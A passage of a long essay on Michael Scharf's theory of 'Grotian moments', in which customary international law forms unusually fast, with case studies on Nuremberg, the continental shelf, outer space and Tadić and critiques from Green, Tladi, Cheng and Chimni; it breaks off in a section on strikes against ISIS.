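# Grotian moments: fast change in customary international law and what it suggests about AI

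## How customary international law forms and what Scharf means by a Grotian moment

Customary international law, or custom, is the body of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Lawyers have long thought of custom as slow to form, and the American law professor Michael Scharf wanted to explain why it sometimes forms quickly. In a series of works that began in 2010, he used the term "Grotian moment" for a period of fundamental change in which a new rule of custom forms much faster than usual and on much less state practice. The name comes from Hugo Grotius (1583–1645), a Dutch scholar and diplomat whose treatise on the law of war and peace many lawyers regard as the starting point of modern international law.

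A treaty binds the states that join it, from a known date and in agreed words, while custom has no text to sign. *Common Convictions and the Interpretation of Custom*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), contrasts treaties, which are essentially promises about future conduct, with custom, which requires only a common conviction that an ongoing practice is mandatory. *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (Scharf 2014) explains that a customary rule binds even states that took no part in making it, including those that did not yet exist, and that no state has a right to withdraw from it.

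### The two elements of custom

The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". This definition covers two elements, state practice and *opinio juris*. State practice is what states do and say, and *opinio juris* is their acceptance that the practice is legally required or permitted. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies international law, kept these two elements in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018).

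Besides physical acts, Scharf lists other forms of practice, including diplomatic letters, legislation, court judgments, military manuals, press statements and votes in international organisations. Silence also counts, especially where one would expect a protest.

*Opinio juris* separates law from habit, courtesy and convenience. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that international law forbade states to prosecute anyone for a collision on the high seas unless the ship at fault flew their own flag, because states had rarely done so. The ICJ's predecessor disagreed, because nothing showed that states had held back out of a sense of legal duty, when they could have done so for lack of interest or a suitable statute.

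New custom forms through an exchange that the Yale lawyer Myres McDougal called claim and response. One state makes a claim, in words or by acting. The state affected accepts or protests, and other states imitate, object or stay quiet. In Scharf's example, the United States seized an al-Qaeda suspect in Libya in October 2013, implicitly claiming that a state may do this without the other state's consent. If Libya and others had not objected, a new rule might have started to form. But Libya protested, and such a protest can strengthen the old rule. This process raises a puzzle about *opinio juris*, because the first state to act can hardly believe that the law already permits what it is doing. Scharf answers that such states usually know they are doing something new and couch it in the language of existing law.

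No formula determines how many states must follow a practice for it to become custom. The practice of specially affected states, those whose interests a rule affects most, counts for more, and their opposition can stop a rule from forming. According to Scharf, scholars who reviewed the ICJ's judgments found that most of the customs it recognised rested on the practice of fewer than a dozen states. Customs based on the practice of so few states are therefore more common than textbooks suggest, at least where no state objects.

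Under the persistent objector rule, a state that opposes a customary rule throughout its formation is not bound by it. In 1951 the ICJ held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the lines that close off bays could not apply to Norway in any event, because Norway had always opposed it. But a state that stays silent while a rule is emerging cannot object afterwards, and neither can a new state or an established state that takes up the activity late. Objection also cannot exempt a state from peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart, so South Africa's long insistence on a right to practise apartheid had no legal effect. States are more likely to miss the chance to object when custom forms quickly, because a foreign ministry has much less time to notice a rule that forms in three years than one that takes forty. Scharf concedes that some states may fear fast custom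 for this reason.

### Why custom is usually slow

Lepard (2022), in *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process*, compares the traditional picture of custom to an ocean liner, slow to reach cruising speed and hard to turn. Custom forms slowly partly because states have to respond to one another's claims, the responses have to form a pattern, and no vote settles the matter. Traditionalists also think the slowness is good, and that unwritten law that binds nearly everyone should be hard to make and change.

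Scharf gives inconsistent figures for how long a practice had to last to become customary law, but all of them are in decades. In *Customary International Law in Times of Fundamental Change* (2013), he reports that France once asked for at least thirty years of practice and the United Kingdom for forty. In an article the following year, he gives forty years for French jurisprudence and thirty for German doctrine. Both passages cite work by the legal scholar Francesco Parisi, but they disagree about France, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

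The International Law Commission has moved away from any such minimum. In a 1950 working paper for the Commission, Manley Hudson called for practice "over a considerable period of time". Conclusion 8 of the Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) requires practice to be general, but if it is, "no particular duration is required". The ICJ had already accepted in its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment that a short period need not prevent a new rule from forming.

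Treaties are often slow. Scharf counts twenty-one years from the start of negotiations on the Law of the Sea Convention to its entry into force, and fifty-three from the first work on an international criminal court to the date its statute took effect.

If custom does not require practice of a particular duration, Scharf's claim that it can form quickly is fairly easy to accept. His claim that it can form from practice that is both recent and sparse is harder to accept, because the practice must still be general.

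### From Falk to the Cambodia tribunal

Richard Falk, a professor at Princeton, coined the phrase "Grotian moment" in 1985. He drew a comparison with Europe at the end of feudalism, when secular states were replacing the Church's authority and the new order needed new norms and institutions. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, used the phrase in the title of a 1995 article on international law in the coming century. He was referring to the new criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which he saw as part of building a new international system. In this broad sense, a Grotian moment is any major change in the international order.

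Scharf (2010), in *Seizing the Grotian Moment*, narrowed the term "Grotian moment" to developments that bring new *customary* rules with unusual speed and acceptance, and his 2013 book applied that meaning to six case studies. A search of law review databases, done for the book, found only sixty-one earlier uses of the term, few of them in his sense. Other scholars had written of "international constitutional moments", for instance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Scharf thought that phrase better suited to changes inside an organisation with a founding charter. He used Grotius as an emblem without claiming much for him, and in 2014 allowed that later writers may have exaggerated his role.

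The narrower meaning came out of litigation. In the autumn of 2008, Scharf spent a sabbatical as special assistant to the international prosecutor at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the tribunal that the UN and Cambodia created to try former Khmer Rouge leaders for the atrocities of 1975–79. His main task was to draft a brief on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that holds people who take part in a shared plan liable for crimes that others commit in it. Scheffer and Dinh (2010) explain that prosecutors value the doctrine because they can use it against senior leaders who commit no violence themselves but may bear the greatest guilt.

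The Yugoslavia tribunal had set out three forms of this liability in its *Tadić* appeal judgment of 1999. In the basic form, everyone in the plan shares the intent to commit the crime. The systemic form covers organised ill-treatment, as in a concentration camp. Under the extended form, a participant is also liable for crimes outside the plan if they were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it and the participant willingly took that risk. Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *The ECCC Issues a Landmark Decision on JCE III* (2010), gives the example of soldiers who agree to pillage a village, one of whom also commits rape. The others may be liable for the rape if they knew it might happen.

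*Tadić* was decided some twenty years after the acts of the Khmer Rouge, and a court may convict only under law that existed at the time of the acts. The prosecution therefore had to show that joint criminal enterprise was already custom by 1975. The defence replied that the trial of the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg and the cases that followed it were too small a sample. Scharf answered in the prosecution's brief that Nuremberg had been a Grotian moment, a change so basic that a new customary rule could arise with exceptional speed. By his account, this was the first use of the term before an international court. The prosecutors filed the brief on 31 December 2008, according to the order of the ECCC (2009) that first ruled on it (Scharf's own footnotes are off by a year). They asked for all three forms of joint criminal enterprise, but Scharf says they filed the brief to defend the extended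 form.

The prosecution initially won in December 2009, when the co-investigating judges accepted joint criminal enterprise for international crimes. The judges had just dismissed a request for sanctions from Ieng Sary's lawyers, who alleged that the prosecutors had failed to disclose a General Assembly resolution relevant to how widely states accepted the Nuremberg Principles. On 20 May 2010, the Pre-Trial Chamber reversed the order in part, holding that the basic and systemic forms of joint criminal enterprise were customary law by 1975–79 but the extended form was not.

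The ECCC's Trial Chamber came to the same result in its *Decision on the Applicability of Joint Criminal Enterprise* (2011). The prosecutors relied heavily on two post-war trials. One concerned seven American airmen who crash-landed on the German island of Borkum and were killed by soldiers and civilians. The court convicted fourteen of the fifteen accused but left no reasoned judgment. The other trial concerned a lynching in Essen, and only a summary of it survives. The convictions might have rested on the extended form or on something else, such as incitement. The judges also looked at seven national legal systems and found that they differed too much to support a general principle of law.

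Scharf writes in his book that the tribunal "ultimately" found joint criminal enterprise applicable because of Nuremberg and the General Assembly's endorsement, and he puts the exception, the extended form, in a footnote. (He had also noted the partial reversal in a footnote to the 2010 article.) His account is accurate for the basic and systemic forms, but the brief was written mainly to win acceptance of the extended form. The Trial Chamber did not use the phrase "Grotian moment" either. It followed the Pre-Trial Chamber in using the ordinary method of examining what the old instruments and cases established. The rulings also did not depend on the law having changed quickly, because almost thirty years separated Nuremberg from 1975, about as long as the strict old view demanded. The Cambodian rulings are compatible with Scharf's idea but give it only weak support.

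### The third factor and the three questions

Custom traditionally has two elements, state practice and *opinio juris*. Scharf adds a third factor, a context of fundamental change, which he says can matter as much as the other two. The change may come from technology, new forms of crimes against humanity, or new means of warfare or terrorism. States then need rules sooner than the usual process could supply them.

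In 2014 Scharf described the context a little differently, as an "accelerating agent". He had toured the Japanese company Kyocera, which makes gemstones quickly under intense heat and pressure, and thought that fundamental change affected custom in a similar way. If the context only speeds up the process rather than being an ingredient in it, every new rule still needs some practice and some *opinio juris*, and the context explains why less practice was enough. This reading fits better with the rest of Scharf's account, since he insists on a foundation of state practice and rejects "instant custom", Bin Cheng's thesis that *opinio juris* can suffice alone.

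To decide whether a case qualifies, Scharf asks three questions:

1. Was the change sufficiently fundamental?
2. Were the extent and duration of state practice much less than custom traditionally requires?
3. Did the rule nevertheless gain recognition as custom?

Scharf offers no threshold for "fundamental", and he repeats another scholar's warning that in times of turmoil it is easy "to spot a turning point that is not there". The third question matters because many upheavals would pass the first two without producing new law.

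Most UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that member states adopt together. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the Assembly power to enact international law, and the other delegations overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The International Law Commission accordingly concluded in 2018 that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may be evidence of one or help one develop. Scharf accepts that limit but thinks resolutions carry more weight in times of fundamental change. Where some practice already exists outside the resolution, a vote can express the *opinio juris* of nearly all states at once and so settle a rule that was still emerging.

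Only some resolutions can have this effect. Scharf looks at whether the text is labelled a recommendation or an "affirmation" of law, whether its wording expresses obligation or hope, and how states explained their votes. Opposition from even a handful of the states most active in the field is enough to prevent the effect. Resolutions are more likely to have it on subjects that no existing rule covers. Adoption by consensus, without a vote, may count for less than a unanimous vote, because governments often come under pressure to keep quiet. Scharf's model is the Assembly's 1946 resolution on the Nuremberg principles, which was a unanimous affirmation on a plainly legal subject. No member called it merely political.

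Scharf suggests that the concept can help governments decide when to seek a resolution and how to draft one so that others will treat it as the final step in forming a new rule. It can also help litigants argue that such a rule exists, and give international courts the confidence to recognise one even when practice is scarce and recent. The advice to governments seems sound whether or not one accepts the theory. The use in court is more awkward, because the third question is whether the rule has already gained recognition, which is usually what the litigant wants the judges to grant.

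## Nuremberg, the continental shelf and outer space as cases of fast legal change

Four of the six case studies in Scharf's 2013 book pass his three-question test: the Nuremberg trial, the continental shelf, outer space, and a 1995 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal. These are fairly standard examples. The *Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law*, which Scharf quotes, says custom has sometimes formed rapidly because of drilling technology, space technology, and moral outrage over Rwanda and Yugoslavia.

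### Nuremberg

On 8 August 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France signed a charter in London for a tribunal to try the surviving Nazi leaders. The charter covered war crimes, crimes against humanity and "crimes against peace", meaning the planning and waging of aggressive war. Nineteen other states joined it. The Nuremberg tribunal delivered its verdict on 1 October 1946, and on 11 December the UN General Assembly unanimously passed Resolution 95(I), which affirmed the principles of international law in the charter and the judgment. The Assembly left a committee to formulate those principles later.

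In *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?*, Scharf (2024) counts 484 days from Japan's surrender to the General Assembly's resolution. State practice in that time consisted of the Nuremberg Charter, the accessions to it, one judgment and the Assembly's vote. Even including the later Allied trials in occupied Germany, he finds only about a dozen cases in three years.

Courts have since relied on the resolution. Scharf lists the ICJ, the Yugoslavia tribunal, the European Court of Human Rights, and national courts in Canada, Bosnia, France and Israel. In the 1962 *Eichmann* case, Israel's Supreme Court reasoned that if every UN member agreed on a statement of existing law, that would be "all but conclusive evidence" of the rule.

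Most of these rulings came decades later, and citing Resolution 95(I) in 2004 does not show that the law was settled in 1946. *Kolk and Kislyiy v. Estonia* (2006) is better evidence that the law changed quickly, because the court had to consider whether the acts were crimes when they were committed. Estonia had convicted two men of helping to deport civilians to the Soviet Union in March 1949, and they argued that this had been lawful at the time. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint and cited the resolution as confirming the "universal validity" of the Nuremberg principles on crimes against humanity. On the court's view, the rule applied to Soviet personnel within four years of the war.

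Bin Cheng believed that custom could form instantly, but he gave Resolution 95(I) less weight. According to *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* (Mejía-Lemos, 2015), Cheng thought that the General Assembly's resolution on genocide, passed the same day, stated existing law, but that Resolution 95(I) lacked consensus.

The legal historian Ziv Bohrer disputes how new the Nuremberg principles were. In *Nuremberg and Grotius's Scholarship as Non-Grotian Moments* (2023), he argues that neither Grotius's 1625 treatise nor the events of 1945 broke with the past in the way usually claimed. Scharf gives the usual account, in which individuals had no criminal responsibility under international law before Nuremberg.

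Pirker and Bohrer, in *World War I*, set out the evidence against treating Nuremberg as a case of fast legal change. From the late Middle Ages, European jurists treated many wrongs besides piracy as crimes against the law of nations. In the nineteenth century, a school of jurists who held that international law binds only states tried to get rid of this idea. It survived for war crimes because military courts went on punishing them. When defendants at Nuremberg argued that the Hague Convention on the laws of war addressed only states, the judges replied that military tribunals had punished individuals for many years. Scholars have also found four international tribunals from 1894 to 1904, including ones in Crete and in China after the Boxer uprising.

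Lawyers at the time overlooked this history. The American delegates to a commission on war crimes in 1919 said there was no precedent for an international criminal court. During the Second World War, Allied military lawyers searched for a mixed tribunal that had actually sat and found none. Pirker and Bohrer attribute this to international lawyers seeing themselves as reformers, and so tending to mistake old rules for new ones.

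Their objection is convincing for war crimes, of which most of the Nuremberg defendants were convicted. It is less convincing for aggression. Kreß (2026), in *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*, accepts that the charge of crimes against peace contained "an element of innovation". Britain and France had wanted to make aggression a crime in 1919, but President Wilson hesitated and his Secretary of State refused, so the Treaty of Versailles referred only to an offence against international morality. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 banned aggressive war without making it a crime.

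The concept of crimes against humanity also predated Nuremberg. Britain, France and Russia used the phrase in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians, and the peace treaty with Turkey provided for a tribunal that never sat. Kreß calls the Nuremberg judgment "a crystallizing moment", which seems right, but by then states had been arguing about the crime of aggression for over a quarter of a century. The change was fast only if measured from 1945. The Allies did, however, quickly extend an existing kind of liability to further crimes and win general agreement to it.

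### The continental shelf

The continental shelf is the shallow seabed that extends from a coast before the ocean floor drops away. Under the older law, a coastal state controlled the seabed beneath its territorial waters, and any state could exploit the seabed further out. Scharf puts the limit of those waters at twelve nautical miles, but the White House in 1945 used the traditional three. The war had greatly improved offshore technology, and the United States wanted new sources of oil.

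US President Harry Truman (1945) proclaimed on 28 September 1945 that the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast belonged to the United States. The White House put the area at 750,000 square miles. Truman called the claim "reasonable and just" because the shelf was an extension of the land and oil deposits often ran out under the sea from the shore. He added that nobody could work the deposits without cooperation from the coast, and that a country had to watch what happened off its shores for its own protection. He said the waters above would remain high seas, open to navigation, and boundaries with neighbours would follow "equitable principles". Scharf thinks the Americans chose legal terms that other states could easily accept and copy.

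Scharf says that no state protested and that half of the world's coastal states made similar claims within five years. *Subsoil of the Sea*, a 1950 report by the American Branch of the International Law Association, also records a "total absence of objection" to the shelf proclamation. Some Latin American governments claimed much more than Truman had. Chile and Peru, for example, claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, and other states protested against claims of that kind. This makes the silence about Truman's claim more significant, because governments evidently objected when a claim threatened shipping or fishing.

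The figure of half looks too high. The report lists fifteen claimants, when the UN had about sixty members, most of them with a coast. The list may be incomplete, but it also contains entries that inflate the count. It includes a Russian declaration of 1916, a British treaty with Venezuela of 1942 and an Argentine decree of January 1944, all earlier than Truman's proclamation. Iran's entry was a bill still before parliament. The claims from the Persian Gulf were not all independent decisions either. Britain controlled the foreign relations of several sheikhdoms there, and in the spring of 1949 British and American officials planned roughly standard proclamations for the Gulf rulers to issue that summer.

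Lawyers disagreed about whether the claims had already made law. The American Branch of the International Law Association and a committee in London both concluded that they had. But the American committee admitted that some members of the association thought this premature and wanted a treaty. It called its own conclusion "a prediction" about what states would do.

In a 1951 arbitration over oil in Abu Dhabi, Lord Asquith found that the continental shelf doctrine was not yet an established rule of international law. A British company claimed that its 1939 concession now covered the shelf as well. The ruler, Sheikh Shakhbut, disagreed and had granted the shelf to an American firm. Asquith sided with the sheikh on that question. A single award in a contract dispute is not strong authority, but Asquith had looked at much the same evidence as the two committees. Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Scharf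 cites for the view that the shelf became custom almost instantly, was advising oil companies that stood to gain if their old concessions reached the shelf.

States wrote the coastal state's right into the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf in 1958, and the ICJ treated it as custom in 1969. Scharf concedes that nobody can say when in the twenty-four years up to 1969 it became law. He borrows the legal scholar Maurice Mendelson's comparison to a building site, which becomes a house at some point between the first stone and the last coat of paint, but not at any exact moment. Twenty-four years is far from instant, though it is less than some traditionalists demanded.

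### The boundary rule that failed

In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the International Court of Justice considered two rules from the Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf and accepted only one as custom. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands could not agree how to divide the shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance, which means drawing the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. The German coast curves inward between those of its neighbours, so equidistance lines from its two ends would converge and leave Germany a small area. Article 6 of the convention prescribed equidistance where neighbours had no agreement and no special circumstances justified another line. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it.

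Denmark and the Netherlands argued first that Germany had accepted Article 6 by its conduct. The judges answered that a state that wanted to be bound could have ratified the treaty. They then had to decide whether the rule had become customary law and so bound Germany anyway.

The judges had no doubt about the right to the shelf itself, which they called the most fundamental rule on the subject and "quite independent" of the convention. They reasoned that a coastal state has this right because it is sovereign over the land, and the shelf is a continuation of that land. The state does not need to proclaim the right, and no other state may exploit the shelf without its consent. The judges' view that the right is inherent in sovereignty is in tension with the idea that Truman's proclamation began to create a new right.

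The court agreed that no other method was as convenient and certain as equidistance, since any competent cartographer could draw the line, but held that convenience does not make a method legally obligatory. In a passage that Scharf quotes, it said that custom can form in a short time only if state practice in that time, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and shows that states generally recognise a legal obligation. Too few states had applied equidistance because they felt legally obliged to. Thirty-nine had joined the convention by then, but it allowed them to opt out of Article 6, which contained the equidistance rule, and Germany had objected as soon as its neighbours began to draw boundaries that hurt it. The court rejected the Danish and Dutch argument by eleven votes to six, according to Refworld's *Analysis of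 North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*.

Scharf cites the North Sea Continental Shelf judgment as authority that custom can form quickly. But the judgment requires practice to be extensive and uniform, so it gives his argument little support where practice was sparse as well as recent.

### Outer space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States followed in January 1958. Foreign aircraft need a state's permission to enter its airspace, and a satellite passes over many countries in a day. Neither government asked for permission for its satellites, and none of the states they flew over protested. Manfred Lachs, one of the six judges who dissented in the North Sea case, used this as his example of how quickly custom could form. Those states may have given up little by staying silent, since a satellite did them no obvious harm and they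 could not stop one.

On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. It said that all states were free to explore and use space, that no state could claim territory there, and that governments were responsible for what their nationals did there. Scharf counts as practice only a few dozen flights by two states and the lack of protest. The Outer Space Treaty put the main principles into binding form in 1967 (not 1969, as Scharf's 2014 article has it), less than ten years after Sputnik.

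Customary law therefore had little more than three years to develop between the declaration and the treaty, and some principles had more support in practice than others. The freedom to put satellites in orbit had a sound basis, since both space powers had relied on it from the start and no state had objected. There was almost no practice behind the ban on claiming territory. No state could have occupied the Moon in 1963, and nobody landed there before the treaty, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence that states felt bound. The *Lotus* judges had made a similar point about states that had not prosecuted. Mejía-Lemos reports that Cheng, who thought the resolutions were not binding in themselves, wrote that the ban "may in time" become custom.

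Custom settled the urgent question of whether satellites needed permission, and the treaty settled most of the others. Scharf points out that the customary rules also bind states that never joined the treaty. This legal effect is important, but it is hard to separate from the treaty's own influence, because nearly all practice in space has taken place since the treaty was signed in 1967.

### The Tadić decision of 1995

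Scharf's fourth case is an October 1995 ruling in the same *Tadić* prosecution that later produced the three forms of joint criminal enterprise. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that individuals could be liable for war crimes in a civil war as well as in a war between states. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, which 124 states have ratified, included such crimes. Scharf says that the Rwanda tribunal affirmed the ruling soon afterwards, but he cites a UN report from February 1995, eight months before the ruling. The Security Council had already written such crimes into the Rwanda tribunal's statute, so the judges did not make the change alone. Mégret (2021), in *The 'Grotian Style' in International Criminal Justice*, nevertheless sees judges as the driving force in this field, above all Antonio Cassese, a scholar who became a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal.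 Mégret objects that these judges took for themselves the authority to make law.

### Rules that permit and rules that punish

Scharf finds that the states behind all four changes presented them as consistent with existing law, and that war or political upheaval often helped bring the changes about. Nuremberg and the shelf claims came just after the Second World War, and *Tadić* after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The new rules were also unfinished, and states went on arguing for years about what counts as aggression, how far the shelf extends and where outer space begins.

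The cases differ in how the rule gained acceptance. UN General Assembly resolutions were central for Nuremberg and outer space. States copied one another's claims to the continental shelf, and a treaty and a court judgment followed.

They also differ in what the rule required of states, and this probably explains more about their speed. The shelf and space rules largely let capable states do what they already wanted. The United States wanted offshore oil, and every other state with a coast could claim the same right. Both space powers wanted to fly satellites. These rules did restrict other states, which could no longer drill off a foreign coast or object to a satellite overhead, but in the 1940s and 1950s few of them could have drilled there and none could have enforced an objection. The quick agreement did not extend to equidistance, which would have taken seabed from Germany and given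 it to its neighbours.

Nuremberg fits this pattern less easily, because it made government leaders liable to punishment. But those punished in 1946 were leaders of defeated countries. Kreß notes that there were ample grounds to charge Stalin over the attacks on Poland, the Baltic states and Finland, but that doing so was politically impossible. States accepted the principle that leaders could be punished within sixteen months of the war's end, but took another half-century to agree on a permanent court that might apply it to their own officials. Estonia eventually applied the principle to the acts of a victorious power when it convicted the two men for the Soviet deportations of 1949. The Soviet Union was one of the four states that had negotiated the Nuremberg charter.

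## Objections to the idea, and cases where fast change failed or is disputed

Scharf's critics mostly accept that custom can form quickly. James Green, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, reviewed the 2013 book and found its core argument hard to dispute. He observed that Truman's claim to the continental shelf was revolutionary in 1945 and commonplace by 1958. The critics question what the idea adds to the ordinary law of custom, whom fast custom serves, and whether the more recent examples are real.

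### Fundamental change as a separate element

Scharf treats a context of fundamental change as a third factor beside state practice and *opinio juris*. Green thinks it belongs within the assessment of state practice. Lawyers have long judged whether practice is sufficient by weighing its duration, its consistency and the number of states that follow it. How much is enough has always depended on circumstances such as the power and interests of the states involved and the importance of the rule, and fundamental change is another such circumstance. Green points out that Scharf himself finds no agreed formula for how many states or years are needed, even in ordinary times. If the amount of practice required is not fixed, no separate element is needed to explain why a small amount is sometimes enough.

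Dire Tladi, a South African lawyer who now sits on the ICJ, sees two possible meanings of "Grotian moment" in *Grotian moments and peremptory norms of general international law* (2021). It may describe an event that spurs states to make law in the ordinary way, in which case the term has little legal significance. Or it may describe an event so important that the law changes before the ordinary process is complete. That would matter legally, but Tladi finds no legal basis for it.

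Scharf seems to accept the modest meaning, since he wrote in 2024 that there are "no legal consequences to calling something a Grotian Moment". But he also wants the concept to embolden judges, and a court that recognised a rule because of the label would be giving the label legal consequences. Most of Green's objection no longer applies if fundamental change is only an "accelerating agent", as Scharf also calls it, and not an element of custom.

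### Instant custom under a new name

Green also suspects that Scharf may have renamed an old idea. Writers most often cite space law and the Truman Proclamation as examples of "instant custom", and both are among Scharf's four successful cases.

Bin Cheng proposed instant custom in a 1965 article about the UN's resolutions on outer space. He started from the fact that states have no legislature above them. Mejía-Lemos quotes him as calling international law "horizontal as opposed to hierarchical", and as tracing the force of all its rules to states' own consent, recognition or acquiescence. Cheng reasoned that if acceptance makes a rule binding, then *opinio juris* is the only true element of custom. Practice normally helps to prove that states accept a rule, but they could show it in other ways, such as by voting for a resolution, and a rule could then form at once. Cheng nevertheless concluded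 that the space resolutions were not binding, even though they are the example later writers most often gave for his thesis.

Most scholars rejected Cheng's thesis of instant custom. The British judge Robert Jennings called the term "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Mejía-Lemos thinks the argument about speed misses Cheng's central claim, that custom has only one element, *opinio juris*. In Mejía-Lemos's view, the way states and courts treat custom does not support that claim. In a 1985 case between Libya and Malta, for example, the ICJ called it "axiomatic" that one looks for custom primarily in the practice and *opinio juris* of states. Cheng's view would also give the General Assembly something close to the law-making power that governments refused it in 1945.

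Scharf replies that all custom needs at least some practice, so no custom is truly instant, and Green agrees. In principle, this separates Scharf's idea from Cheng's, but how far depends on how little practice Scharf will accept. The ban on claiming territory in space is a good test because hardly any practice supported it in 1963. If Scharf counts the ban as custom from that year, he is relying almost entirely on the General Assembly's vote, much as Cheng's theory would allow. If he does not, his outer space example covers little more than the freedom to orbit satellites.

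Michael Wood, who led the International Law Commission's work on identifying custom, takes a position between Cheng and the traditionalists. In *Between 'Time Immemorial' and 'Instant Custom'* (2021), Omri Sender and Wood accept that custom requires no particular duration, but say that some time must always pass and that lawyers should treat claims of rapid development with a degree of caution. Scharf could agree with all of this. The caution matters most for claims about recent events, to which states have had little time to respond.

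### The problem of hindsight

Another objection comes from the wording of Scharf's test rather than from a published critic. His third question is whether the rule gained recognition as custom despite the thin practice. Usually nobody can answer this until years later, so the test can identify past Grotian moments but cannot establish that one is under way. The test also protects the theory from counterexamples, because it counts upheavals that produce new law as confirmation and excludes those that do not.

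Jean d'Aspremont comes near this objection in *The Custom-Making Moment in Customary International Law*, though he is writing about custom in general and not about Scharf's test. He argues that lawyers always presume that practice and *opinio juris* came together at some past moment to make a rule, but never locate that moment. Courts look for practice and acceptance in the present. In 2013, the International Law Commission dropped the word "formation" from the title of its project on custom and concentrated on how to identify existing rules.

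If d'Aspremont is right, measurements of how fast a rule formed are less exact than they look. For instance, Scharf's count of days for Nuremberg measures how long the General Assembly took to adopt its resolution, but the principles may have become custom earlier or later.

In Scharf's defence, historians also recognise most turning points only afterwards, and this does not make the concept useless. Observers can ask his first two questions while events are unfolding, which at least gives them some idea where to look. He has also made a forecast about climate change, so readers can check the theory against an outcome he did not know in advance.

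### Whom fast custom favours

When a rule can form from little practice, the states that act first, often powerful ones, have more influence over it. Cannizzaro (2024) attributes sudden upheavals in custom mainly to states that radically contest the existing law because it does not suit their interests. Truman's proclamation, although politely worded, fits this description.

The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni makes the most thorough critique along these lines, though it concerns custom as a whole rather than Scharf's concept in particular. In *Customary International Law* (2018), he argues that custom grew up with European capitalism and still serves it. He criticizes both traditional custom, which rests on long practice, and a "modern" version that can develop faster because it gives more weight to *opinio juris* and UN resolutions. In his view, the modern version exists to fill gaps in the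 law that global capitalism needs filled. Poorer states tend to accept the resulting rules because many of them, such as those on human rights, have progressive content.

Chimni also describes how the ordinary doctrines of custom weaken poorer states' influence. Records of these states' practice are often unavailable, so lawyers rely on what rich states have done and on what Western scholars have written. Even when the records exist, poorer states' practice can count for little because specially affected states are given extra weight. Chimni thinks Western scholarship invented the persistent objector rule to protect powerful states as former colonies began to use custom for their own ends.

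TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* gives the example of the United States' response to the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of the customary laws of war. The United States objected that the study treated all states' practice alike. It wanted more weight for states with greater experience of armed conflict, which would give the countries that fight most the most say over the laws of war.

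Decolonisation shows how the criteria for fast change can work against weaker states. In 1962 and 1974, newly independent states used General Assembly resolutions on natural resources and economic rights to challenge Western views on compensation for foreign property that a government takes over. The end of the colonial empires was surely a fundamental change, but Chimni (2021), in *The Grotian Tradition, Grotian Moment, and Decolonization*, writes that the effort to transform the colonial legal order failed. He would reserve the term "Grotian moment" for developments that profoundly affect both territory and capital, with international law playing a significant part, and he doubts that decolonisation qualifies. The failure is consistent with Scharf's own criteria for resolutions, under which a few leading states can prevent a resolution from changing customary law.

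Powerful states do not always get their way. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that colonial peoples had a right to self-determination, with Britain, France and the United States abstaining. In 2019 the ICJ advised that this right was already custom by the second half of the 1960s. *Customary Law in the Postmodern World Disorder*, a reply to Chimni, argues that custom could not perform basic functions such as regulating statehood and war if only Western states accepted it and others opposed it. Lepard is also more hopeful than Chimni that custom can serve poorer countries. Chimni sees a possible role for the resolutions of international organisations in a fairer system, so he objects more to who controls the process than to its speed.

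### Kosovo and September 11

Scharf's 2013 book includes two cases that failed his test. The first was the use of force to stop atrocities, as when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over its treatment of the Albanians in Kosovo, without Security Council authorisation. Some lawyers later defended such action under the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its own people. The second was the wider right of self-defence that the United States claimed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which covered pre-emptive strikes and attacks on non-state groups abroad.

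According to Green, Scharf found that the context of change had not been enough to win either claim wider support, at least not yet. Green largely agrees with the result, though he expects others to disagree. The reasoning illustrates the hindsight problem because it judges the size of a change by its legal effect, even though hardly anyone in 2001 thought the attacks were a minor event.

A better explanation may be that both claims conflicted with a strong existing rule, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Tladi argues in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law* that the principles that give a legal system its character must have some resistance to change. The use of satellites did not conflict with any such principle.

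Scharf later changed his mind about both subjects. The title of a 2019 article says that air strikes on Syria the year before "have changed" the law on humanitarian intervention. The list of Grotian moments in his 2024 article omits those strikes but includes the response to ISIS, the armed group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014.

### The war against ISIS

The United States and several allies began bombing ISIS in August 2014. Iraq had agreed to strikes on its territory, but Syria had not, and it protested that strikes there violated international law. The American government answered that it was defending Iraq, and that a state may attack an armed group in another country if that country's government is unable or unwilling to suppress the group.

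On the older view, such an attack was lawful only if the other state effectively controlled the group. In its 2005 judgment in a case between Congo and Uganda, the ICJ's majority left open whether states could defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, though Scharf reads the judgment as upholding the older view. Two judges, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, wrote separately that states could defend themselves against such attacks. Kooijmans thought it "unreasonable" to deny a state self-defence merely because its attacker was not a state.

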